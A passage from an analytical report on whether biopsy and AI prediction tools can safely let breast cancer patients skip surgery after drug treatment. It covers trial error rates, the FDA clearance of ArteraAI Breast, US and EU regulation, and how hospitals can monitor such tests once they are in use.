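| Study | Remaining cancers | Missed | False-negative rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD Anderson pilot, one centre | 21 | 1 | 5% (0–24%) |
| RESPONDER, Germany | 208 | 37 | 18% (13–24%) |
| MICRA, Netherlands | 78 | 29 | 37% (27–49%) |
| NRG-BR005, United States and Canada | 36 | 18 | 50% (33–67%) |

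In the pilot, *Biopsy feasibility trial for breast cancer*, biopsy missed one of 21 cancers, but with so few cancers the true miss rate could have been far higher. MICRA used a thinner needle than RESPONDER and took eight cores, according to *De-escalating breast and axillary surgery in breast cancer*. MICRA's biopsies missed 37% of remaining cancers overall and 47% in patients whose tumour had disappeared on MRI. The test worked worse in the patients to whom doctors would most want to offer it, probably because they had little cancer left for the needle to hit.

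The NRG-BR005 trial accepted only patients whose cancer had vanished, or nearly so, on mammography, ultrasound and MRI. Its target was for surgery to find no cancer in at least 90% of patients with a clear biopsy. Basik, Cecchini and colleagues report in *Breast tumor-bed biopsy for pathological complete response prediction* that the figure was 78.3%. Of the 101 patients they could assess, 64% had no cancer left, so a clear biopsy raised a patient's chance of being cancer-free by only 14 percentage points. Specialists who reviewed the scans centrally found that only 62 of the 101 had met the imaging rules. Among those 62, surgery found no cancer in 86.8% of patients with a clear biopsy. This suggests that the rules matter and that ordinary hospitals find them hard to follow.

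### The "intelligent" biopsy

In most of these errors, the biopsy was clear but other information, such as a large mass still visible on the scan, might have given reason to doubt it. Pfob, Sidey-Gibbons and colleagues, in *Intelligent Vacuum-Assisted Biopsy to Identify Breast Cancer Patients with Pathologic Complete Response*, trained a machine-learning model that combines the biopsy result with data on the patient, the tumour and the imaging to estimate the chance that cancer remains in the breast or lymph nodes. RESPONDER had recorded, for example, each woman's age, her tumour's subtype, its size on the scan after treatment, the needle used and the number of cores taken.

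The team developed the model on 318 RESPONDER patients with HER2-positive, triple-negative or fast-growing HR-positive cancer, using tenfold cross-validation. They then tested it on 45 patients from a separate trial. The patient counts in the table are calculated from the rates and intervals in The ASCO Post's *Can An Intelligent Vacuum-Assisted Biopsy Algorithm Reliably Identify Patients With Breast Cancer*.

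| | Development patients | External patients |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining cancers missed by the model | 9 of 174 (5.2%) | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| 95% interval | 2.4–9.6% | 0–13.7% |
| Missed by the biopsy alone | 32.8% | 28.0% |
| Missed by imaging and biopsy together | 16.7% | 12.0% |
| Patients without cancer whom the model cleared | 54 of 144 (37.5%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The biopsy alone did worse here than in the main RESPONDER analysis, partly because these figures include cancer in the lymph nodes, which a needle in the breast can't reach.

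The model clearly improves on the biopsy, but its false-negative rate of 5.2% makes it look safer than it is. Of the 63 development patients it would have spared surgery, nine (one in seven) still had cancer, though some of the nine may have had only in situ cancer. In the external group, all eight women it cleared were free of cancer, but with so few women, the true cancer-free share could be as low as 63%.

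The uncertainty when a test misses nothing is easy to work out. If the true false-negative rate is $p$, the chance of missing none of $n$ cancers is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If 50 patients have remaining cancer and none are missed, $p$ is 1 − 0.05^(0.02), or 5.8%. The approximation 3/$n$ gives 6%.

| Remaining cancers, none missed | Upper 95% limit |
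|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The upper bound of 13.7% for the 25 external patients is slightly higher than the 11.3% here because Pfob and colleagues used a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one. Both bounds are above the 10% limit that RESPONDER set, so missing no cancers in 25 patients can't rule out a true rate above that limit. One missed cancer would have raised the observed rate from 0% to 4%.

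### Radiotherapy without surgery

The biopsy trials measure how much cancer would remain without surgery, but not what would happen to the patients. Kuerer and colleagues tested that directly at seven US centres, led by MD Anderson. Between 2017 and 2021 they enrolled 50 women aged 40 or over who had a single HER2-positive or triple-negative tumour of up to 5 cm, with no or limited spread to the lymph nodes. To be eligible, patients could have no more than 2 cm of tumour visible on imaging after standard drug treatment without immunotherapy. Doctors then took at least 12 cores around the clip with a wide needle.

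The biopsy found cancer in 19 women, who had standard surgery. The other 31 had no invasive or in situ cancer in the cores. They did not have breast surgery, but had radiotherapy to the whole breast, with an extra dose where the tumour had been. Eight of the 31 initially had cancer in the lymph nodes. Surgeons removed selected nodes from these eight, including the ones originally affected, and found no cancer.

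After a median of 55.4 months, all 31 patients were alive and none had a recurrence in the breast or elsewhere. The formula gives an upper limit of 9% on the recurrence rate for all 31, but only 14 had been followed for the full five years, and for those 14 alone the limit is 19%. The true five-year limit lies between the two, so a recurrence rate like the 10% seen in the British and French patients who had surgery remains possible.

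It is also unclear why nobody relapsed. If this biopsy had missed cancers as often as RESPONDER's did, about four of the 31 women would have had cancer left in the breast. Perhaps it missed fewer, since the team took many cores and chose patients carefully. Radiotherapy may also have destroyed any cancer that remained. If so, doctors could accept a higher false-negative rate than they now assume, although a patient with undetected cancer would still not get the drugs for residual disease. Kuerer and colleagues argue that missed cancer should usually come back early, which makes the result encouraging. But they note that HER2-positive cancers with hormone receptors, which 18 of the 50 women had, can recur later.

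### Newer trials, and where AI comes in

Kuerer and colleagues have since added a further group of patients, and other teams have started trials that omit surgery. The largest is OPTIMIST in South Korea, with 533 planned participants. According to *Is It Possible to Accurately Evaluate the Tumor Bed After Neoadjuvant Chemotherapy*, patients qualify if MRI shows no more than 1 cm of tumour, enhancing less than 1.6 times as much as its surroundings. A vacuum-assisted biopsy must then show no cancer. The researchers will compare five-year disease-free survival with that of earlier patients who had a pCR and surgery. The first patient joined in September 2022, and BiotechHunter's *Omission of Breast Surgery for Breast Cancer Patients With pCR on MRI* lists the completion date as June 2031.

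The Japanese trial JCOG1806, for HER2-positive cancer that had not spread to the nodes, relies less on biopsy and requires one only when the tumour has hormone receptors. *De-escalation of breast surgery for early stage breast cancer* reports that 196 of its 340 patients had no detectable tumour left on examination and imaging. In TRAIN-3, a tumour that had disappeared on MRI was much more likely to be a pCR if it was HR-negative, which gives some support for treating the two groups differently. But 13% of the HR-negative patients whose tumours had disappeared on MRI did not have pCR, and NRG-BR005 allowed no more than 10% of clear results to be wrong. The European Institute of Oncology is running a smaller trial, with 77 planned patients (*Vabb After Neoadjuvant Therapy to Avoid Surgery-pCR to Avoid Breast Surgery*).

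None of these trials uses an AI model to choose who goes without surgery. The closest is RESPONDER AI, a prospective trial at several hospitals that the DFG has funded since 2024. Pfob and his colleagues aim to prove that the intelligent biopsy can exclude remaining cancer as accurately as surgery. They plan to leave out surgery only in a later randomised trial. If RESPONDER AI follows RESPONDER's statistical plan, it will need about 238 patients with remaining cancer, nearly ten times as many as in the external test. The DFG estimates that about 10% of all women with breast cancer could eventually avoid surgery.

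### Safeguards

The trials admit only patients in whom an error is less likely or less harmful, and most set their limit for errors in advance. RESPONDER and NRG-BR005 show why a preset limit matters. Both had some favourable results, such as those with the widest needle in RESPONDER or those in HER2-positive patients in NRG-BR005, in whom 90% of biopsies that found no cancer were correct. Without a preset limit, either team could have presented its best subgroup as the main finding. Instead, Heil and colleagues concluded that the method needed refining before anyone omitted surgery, and Basik and colleagues concluded that their results did not support omitting it.

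Stopping rules protect patients while a trial is running. The RESPONDER team planned to check after 300 patients whether too many cancers had been missed for the trial to succeed. Enrolment in NRG-BR005 closed in June 2019 for a similar check (NRG Oncology's *Breast-conserving treatment without surgery not supported at this time*). When surgery is omitted, researchers count recurrences instead of missed cancers. Kuerer and colleagues used a Bayesian rule, which updates the estimated risk as results come in. For example, a trial might stop once there is a 90% probability that the recurrence rate exceeds 10%. If researchers initially treat every recurrence rate as equally likely, one recurrence among the first 15 patients puts that probability at 51%, two at 79%, and three at 93%, which would stop the trial.

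Such a rule can take effect only after cancers have come back, by which time many more patients may have joined. The OPTIMIST team plans an interim analysis when half the patients have enrolled and the median follow-up is one year, and a safety board will then decide whether to continue (*Omission of breast surgery for predicted pCR patients*). Recurrences that take two or three years to appear would not yet show.

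Long follow-up is therefore part of the treatment. The MD Anderson patients had an examination and a mammogram every six months for five years. Based on these checks, doctors recommended a further biopsy for 11 of the 31 women, and every biopsy was benign. A woman who avoids surgery may still face more biopsies and some weeks of worry.

Patients need to know this, and how uncertain the error rates are, before they consent. In RESPONDER, the biopsy could not benefit the women who had it, so Heil and colleagues considered a detailed explanation essential. In the MD Anderson trial, the women were giving up a treatment known to work. Their average score on a 100-point scale of regret about the decision fell from 15.2 at the start to 2.5 after five years, but none of them had had a recurrence by then.

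## What regulators and professional bodies require: the FDA's decision on a breast slide test

Entry rules, a stopping rule and years of extra checks protected the women who went without surgery in the MD Anderson trial. When a company sells a prediction test for everyday care, patients depend instead on regulators, professional bodies and the hospitals that use it. A test closely related to the slide-based pCR predictors has already passed FDA review, and the evidence is public.

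On 4 May 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared ArteraAI Breast, software from the Californian company Artera, as a Class II (moderate-risk) device. The software estimates the risk that a cancer will appear elsewhere in the body (distant metastasis) within five and ten years of surgery, rather than the chance of pCR. But it combines a digital slide with a few clinical facts, as Ataraxis Breast NEO does, so the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* gives a good idea of what the maker of a pCR predictor would have to prove.

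### From a surgical slide to a risk group

The test is for patients with HR-positive, HER2-negative cancer that has spread to no more than a few lymph nodes. A laboratory scans slides of the surgically removed tumour, and a pathologist confirms that the slides contain cancer. Staff check that each image is sharp and shows all the tissue, then upload the slides with the highest tumour grade, along with the patient's age, tumour size and lymph-node status. The software calculates a score and classifies patients above a single cutoff as "High" risk and the rest as "Low". A pathologist reviews the report before it goes to the doctor.

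Artera used the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. It compared the breast test with its own prostate cancer test, which reads biopsies. The two products use the same type of software and give the same type of result, but accuracy in prostate cancer does not show accuracy in breast cancer, so Artera also had to supply breast cancer data. A company developing a test to predict pCR might find this route harder, because the FDA would have to accept that predicting response to drugs is the same intended use as predicting spread.

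Artera trained the software on 8,549 patients from four trials. It set the cutoff using 946 patients held back from that group and 3,386 from two other trials. The algorithm is locked. Artera chose the cutoff partly to make both risk groups large enough for a later statistical test, a practical reason that doesn't tie the cutoff to any treatment decision. In I-SPY 2, researchers instead chose cutoffs based on how often a prediction of pCR had to be right.

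### The same tissue, scanned thirty times

A locked algorithm gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image. But two scans of one slide always differ slightly, so the FDA also needed to know how much the score changes between scans.

Three American laboratories scanned slides from 50 patients on two scanner models, one from Philips and one from Leica. Each laboratory scanned each sample once a day for five days on each model, which gave 15 scans per sample per model. For 45 of the 50 samples, all 30 scans led to the same risk group. The table shows the other five. It is based on the assumption that each sample is numbered the same way in both of the FDA's tables, which the similar scores suggest.

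| Sample | Philips, average score | Philips, scans rated High | Leica, average score | Leica, scans rated High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30.4 | 7 of 15 | 33.6 | 15 of 15 |
| 26 | 31.6 | 13 of 15 | 28.3 | 0 of 15 |
| 27 | 33.3 | 14 of 15 | 29.3 | 0 of 15 |
| 28 | 36.1 | 15 of 15 | 31.4 | 12 of 15 |
| 30 | 39.7 | 15 of 15 | 31.0 | 9 of 15 |

The cutoff is about 30, so these are mostly borderline cases. Samples 26 and 27 would usually be High on one scanner and always Low on the other. The FDA's summary analyses each scanner separately and gives no measure of agreement between them. The 16 samples that scored highest on the Philips machines all had Leica averages one to four points lower. This difference does not change the risk group for patients far above the cutoff.

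The laboratory mattered too. On the Philips scanners, one laboratory rated sample 25 Low five times out of five, another rated it High five times out of five, and the remaining one rated it Low three times. Scanning again in the same place would therefore not have helped much. The variation in a score has a part that arises within a laboratory (a standard deviation of 0.48 points for this sample) and a part that arises between laboratories (1.18 points). They combine as

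$$\sqrt{0.48^2 + 1.18^2} = 1.27$$

Averaging five scans from one laboratory divides the first squared term by five, which lowers the total only to 1.19. A scan from a different laboratory would provide more information.

A change of group matters to the patient because the report also gives the observed risk for her range of scores. Distant metastases occurred within five years in 1.4% of patients who scored from 25 to 30 and 6.6% of those who scored between 30 and 50. A woman with sample 25's tumour could receive either figure, depending on where the slide was scanned. Her doctor can see from the score that she is close to the cutoff, but the software has no category for borderline results. Such cases aren't rare, since 29% of patients in the clinical study scored between 25 and 30.

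The laboratories repeated only the scan, so the study doesn't show whether a second slice of the same tumour, or a slide stained elsewhere, would get the same score. A pCR predictor would need tests of both even more, because a needle biopsy samples only a small part of the tumour and another core may look different.

### A clinical study of 1,271 patients

The main evidence of accuracy came from the records of 1,271 patients at three US sites. All had surgery in 2006 or later and received hormone therapy, and some also had chemotherapy. None had taken part in the trials used for training. The table shows the share of patients with distant metastases in each risk group.

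| Patients | Number | Five years, Low | Five years, High | Ten years, Low | Ten years, High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,271 | 0.9% | 8.7% | 2.8% | 16.6% |
| White | 1,069 | 0.9% | 9.7% | 2.8% | 20.1% |
| African American | 140 | 1.4% | 6.4% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Any chemotherapy | 292 | 2.1% | 8.8% | 3.3% | 17.0% |
| Hormone therapy only | 832 | 0.7% | 7.3% | 2.8% | 12.4% |

The software clearly separates low-risk patients from higher-risk ones. But 81% of the patients came from one site and only 54 came from the smallest, so the evidence is closer to a large test in one hospital than to three independent tests.

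The results for African American patients are less certain. The test rated 45% of them High, compared with 33% of White patients, although fewer of them had distant metastases within ten years (4.5% against 8.5%). It may therefore overstate their risk. But only six African American patients had metastases, and their estimated ten-year risk ranges from 2.4% to 16.1% in the High group and from 0.8% to 12.3% in the Low group. These ranges overlap too much to show whether the test separates higher-risk from lower-risk African American patients at ten years. In the training trials that recorded race, about 5% of patients were Black. The FDA cleared the test and included these figures in its public summary.

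High-risk patients who had chemotherapy did slightly worse than those who had only hormone therapy. Doctors had chosen chemotherapy for the patients who worried them most, so the comparison can't show whether it helped. HealthDay's *FDA Clears ArteraAI Breast for Breast Cancer Risk Stratification* (2026) calls the test "prognostic and predictive", but the FDA cleared it only for prognosis, meaning the likely course of the disease.

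Three other gaps would matter for any pCR predictor that followed this example. The summary contains no comparison with a simple rule based on age, tumour size, lymph nodes and grade, so it doesn't show how much the slide adds. The percentages printed in a patient's report come from these same 1,271 people, and the summary doesn't describe checking those percentages in another group. Most importantly, the study was retrospective and no doctor used the score to choose treatment, so it doesn't show whether patients live longer or avoid unnecessary drugs when their doctors have the test.

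A developer of a test that predicts pCR could fill the last gap sooner than Artera can, because the result of neoadjuvant treatment is known within about six months, while distant metastases take years to appear.

### Security and a plan for new scanners

Artera also had to show that outsiders could not easily tamper with the software or steal patient data. It gave the FDA a threat model (an analysis of how an attacker might get in), a list of every software component, and plans for handling weaknesses found after launch. Laboratories send images to Artera's servers under an anonymous patient number, so a mistake in matching numbers to patients could do as much harm as an attack.

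The FDA's decision includes a predetermined change control plan, which lets Artera add other FDA-cleared scanners and their file formats without applying again. Artera must first repeat the validation it did for the Philips scanner, confirm that the existing scanners still work as before, and update the instructions. The acceptance limits are not public. Since the FDA accepted two scanners that appear to put samples 26 and 27 in different groups, an added scanner could probably differ by a similar amount.

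The plan doesn't let Artera retrain the algorithm or move the cutoff. The developer of a pCR model might want a plan that allows recalibration, because drugs change faster than slides. The plan could state in advance how many local patients must have received a new regimen before anyone adjusts the probabilities, and how well calibrated the adjusted probabilities must be.

### Three routes in the United States

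American developers of a pCR predictor can fall under three sets of rules, depending on who runs the test and what data it uses.

A company that sells software for other laboratories or hospitals to run needs FDA authorisation, as Artera did. In May 2026, HealthDay described ArteraAI Breast as the only FDA-cleared tool that uses digital pathology to sort breast cancer patients by risk. A slide-based pCR predictor would probably have counted as such a tool, so probably none had been cleared by then. That description doesn't cover predictors that use MRI or gene activity. Doctors in I-SPY 2.2 receive MRI predictions under an investigational exemption, which permits their use in the trial but not their sale.

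Laboratory-developed tests such as NEO face much lighter rules. In 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have brought them under its device requirements, but a federal court struck it down in 2025. The laboratory still needs a CLIA certificate. CLIA inspectors check the quality of laboratory work, such as staff training and whether measurements are repeatable, but not whether a result predicts what will happen to the patient. Such a test may be as good as a cleared one, but no regulator publishes a summary of its weaknesses, so doctors have to rely on what the company chooses to release.

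In 2016 Congress exempted software from the device rules if it supports a doctor's decision and meets four conditions. The software must not analyse a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic instrument (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). It must work with medical information about the patient and offer recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

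Any pCR model that reads a scan or slide fails the image condition, even if its predictions come with a clear explanation. The German clinical equation has a much better chance of exemption, since it uses only items from the patient's file and a doctor can see what each one contributes. A neural network that reads the text of biopsy reports meets the image condition, but a doctor could hardly follow how it reached a prediction of 62%.

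The FDA revised its reading of these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January. Covington reports that critics of the 2022 version thought it added conditions that Congress had not written. According to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the new version keeps the overall framework and should allow some new kinds of output. The agency did not ask for public comment first, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of this size (*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). The image condition is part of the statute, so guidance can't remove it.

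### Europe: device rules now, AI rules in 2028

Europe regulates software that reads scans under its Medical Devices Regulation and tests on tissue or blood under its In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation. A product that meets the rules carries a CE mark. For all but the lowest-risk products, an independent organisation called a notified body must first check the evidence. Artera says that its breast and prostate tests both have CE marks. Unlike in the United States, these regulations also cover tests that a hospital develops for its own patients, but with lighter requirements.

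Europe would regulate a pCR predictor according to its risk class. Specialists convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) suggest the highest class for AI that predicts outcomes, which is Class III for devices and Class D for diagnostic tests (Aldea, Salto-Tellez and colleagues, *ESMO basic requirements for AI-based biomarkers in oncology (EBAI)*). Class III seems right for software that could lead a doctor to withhold a life-saving drug. Class D is more doubtful, because the regulation reserves it mainly for blood grouping and dangerous infections and lists cancer tests under Class C. A notified body would have to assess the product in either case.

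The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, including any system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs a notified body's assessment. The developer must manage risks throughout the product's life, use suitable training data, keep technical records and automatic logs, tell users about the system's limits, and design it so that people can oversee it. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) reported in the spring that negotiators had kept medical AI in the high-risk category.

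The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to postpone the duties, and the new dates have been law since 27 July 2026.

| Date | What it means for medical AI |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission's guidelines on combining AI Act and device duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which overlapping duties developers may limit |
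| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for guidance on monitoring products after sale |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Systems for use by public authorities must comply, even if they were on the market before 2028 |

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that the 2028 date was originally 2 August 2027. Products already on the market by the 2028 date may stay there without meeting the new duties unless their design changes significantly. A company that sold a pCR model in 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged for years, while one that retrained its model for a new drug would probably have to meet the full requirements, even though the older model might be less accurate. Systems for public authorities lose this protection in 2030, which may limit the problem in countries where hospitals are public.

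The rules may change again, because in December 2025 the European Commission (2025) proposed revising both device regulations and the AI Act's list of product laws. The device regulations would then become the main framework for medical AI. Machinery makers have a similar arrangement, and in *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026), Morgan Lewis regrets that device makers don't. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has approved its own version with limited changes. The Council of the EU (2026) reported that the Parliament hoped to vote early in 2027, so until then developers have to plan for the 2028 date.

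### What cancer specialists ask for

After a regulator allows a product to be sold, hospitals still have to decide whether to use it. Aldea and colleagues regard regulatory approval as necessary but not sufficient, and point out that clinical validation data were missing for more than 40% of FDA-approved AI devices in 2024. Their panel of 37 experts voted in four rounds, counting agreement by at least 75% as consensus, and sorted AI biomarkers into classes that need different evidence.

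| Class | What the AI does | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | Measures a known marker as a pathologist would, such as HER2 staining | Agreement with at least two experts who haven't seen its results |
| B | Estimates a known marker from other data, such as a mutation from an ordinary slide | Comparison with the standard test |
| C1 | Predicts the course of the disease, whatever the treatment | High-quality data from past patients or trials |
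| C2 | Predicts the effect of a treatment | Comparison of at least two treatment groups, and a prospective trial if the treatment is new |

ArteraAI Breast belongs in class C1, and its 1,271-patient study provides the kind of evidence that class needs. Aldea and colleagues expected the FDA to put all of class C in its highest-risk category, which requires a much fuller review. The agency put ArteraAI Breast one category lower, so developers of similar tests may face less scrutiny than the ESMO panel expected.

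A pCR predictor that helps a doctor choose between drugs belongs in class C2. The panel's main measure for this class is the interaction between the score and the treatment, which Ataraxis has not reported for NEO. An AUC is not enough. For standard drugs, most of the experts thought that a prospective study might be needed, but they did not reach consensus, because the effects of these drugs are well known and good data from past patients may be enough. The argument for using past data is weaker when doctors would use the test to leave out a standard drug, since nobody has much experience of patients treated that way.

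For all classes, the panel wants an independent validation group that shares no patients, data sources or collection methods with the training data. The results should hold across scanners and laboratory protocols, and developers should report calibration and more than one measure of accuracy. The panel recommends, but does not require, fairness between groups of patients and experiments that check what a network relies on, such as hiding the tumour in an image to see whether accuracy drops.

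The panel also asks developers to calculate the size of a validation study in advance. It says, for example, that a study of 2,750 patients, 550 of whom have the outcome, would measure an AUC to within 0.047 either way. That looks like a mistake, because the usual formula gives 0.047 as the width of the whole interval for an AUC of 0.80. About 600 patients would be enough for a margin of 0.05 on each side.

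Patients should know when AI has a real influence on their treatment. Aldea and colleagues cite the ethics committee of the German Medical Association, which requires explicit consent when AI replaces a doctor's judgement, unless a doctor checks that the result is plausible. For a pCR prediction, this check can catch a predicted chance of 90% in a subtype where one patient in ten responds, but not a prediction of 60% when the true chance is 40%.

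The DECIDE-AI guideline (2022) applies to the first use of a test on current patients and has 17 reporting items specific to AI and ten general ones. Researchers should describe who used the system, how it fitted into the working day, how easy it was to use and how long users took to learn it. They should also report how often users followed or rejected its advice, what errors occurred, who could have come to harm, and whether anyone changed the software during the study. Like TRIPOD+AI, the guideline covers only reporting, so a study can follow every item and still find that the tool is unsafe.

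### Keeping a test safe in daily use

A test can pass every review and still go wrong later, when a scanner needs repair, a laboratory changes its dye or doctors adopt a new drug. The ESMO panel therefore wants continuous automated monitoring, with alerts that prompt someone to look for the cause. For a pCR predictor, monitoring starts with each patient and the data used to calculate her score.

Staff or software can catch blurred images, torn tissue and a missing corner of the slide before the test runs. A clear image from a patient outside the test's approved group is harder to catch. ArteraAI Breast takes age, tumour size and lymph-node status, but not HER2 status or earlier treatment, so it can't detect this error and the pathologist has to notice it. A pCR predictor should require the subtype and the planned drugs, and return no score if either lies outside the data on which its developers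 tested it. It also needs to reject images unlike any in its training data, because a network will otherwise produce a probability for almost any image.

Patients for whom the software gives no result will usually get the standard treatment, as patients without a usable scan did in I-SPY 2, and someone should count them. A sudden rise in their number may be the earliest sign that a scanner has changed, and a steady high rate in one group of women means those women are missing whatever benefit the test offers.

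Every score should be recorded with the software version, scanner and cutoff used. Otherwise, a hospital that finds an error can't identify the affected patients. Aldea and colleagues ask developers to compare each update with the previous version on past cases before releasing it. An update can improve average accuracy and still cause harm. If it changes the category for 8% of patients, some of them may be in the middle of a treatment that the old version influenced, and their doctors need to know.

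Drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, takes a long time to detect from patients' outcomes. Suppose a hospital scores 20 patients a month, the model predicts an average pCR rate of 40%, and a new drug raises the true rate to 55%. The hospital would need about 85 results to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would score that many patients in just over four months, but the last of them would have surgery about six months later. By then, the model would have given about 200 women probabilities that were too low. If the true rate rose by only five points, the hospital would need about 760 results, or more than three years of patients. Detecting a fall in AUC from 0.79 to 0.70 would take about 250 results.

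Hospitals can shorten the delay by pooling their results and by checking the inputs as well as the outcomes. A laboratory could keep 20 reference slides and rescan them every month and after every scanner repair. In Artera's study, scores from repeat scans of a sample in one laboratory typically varied by about half a point, so a shift of two or three points across all the slides would be noticeable the same day. Rescanning wouldn't detect a new drug, which leaves the slides unchanged. The simplest way to catch that is to have someone tell the laboratory whenever the hospital's standard regimen changes.

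Once doctors act on the scores, a hospital will have the same difficulty measuring accuracy as the Ataraxis registry. It should at least record the prediction, the doctor's original plan and the treatment given. It can then analyse patients whose treatment stayed the same separately from those whose treatment changed, although the two groups will differ in other ways.

At a PPV of 75%, a quarter of positive predictions are wrong, and reporting every one would bury the important cases. Staff should instead report a score attached to the wrong patient, a result from an unapproved scanner or version, a test used outside its approved group, and any case in which a patient lost effective treatment because of the score. They should also report a run of high-confidence errors, even if each has an innocent explanation. American and European device rules require manufacturers to report serious harm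 to regulators, but manufacturers can report only what hospitals tell them. When a test influences drug choice, the harm may be a recurrence three years later that nobody connects with the score.

A named person needs to be responsible for all of this. Aldea and colleagues list unclear responsibility for the consequences as one reason hospitals have been slow to adopt AI biomarkers. In Artera's process, a pathologist approves each report, but that is different from monitoring the test over time. The AI Act will require hospitals that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. For a pCR predictor, that person should see every alert and incident, know which regimens the model covers, and be able to switch the model off the same day without asking its vendor or developers.
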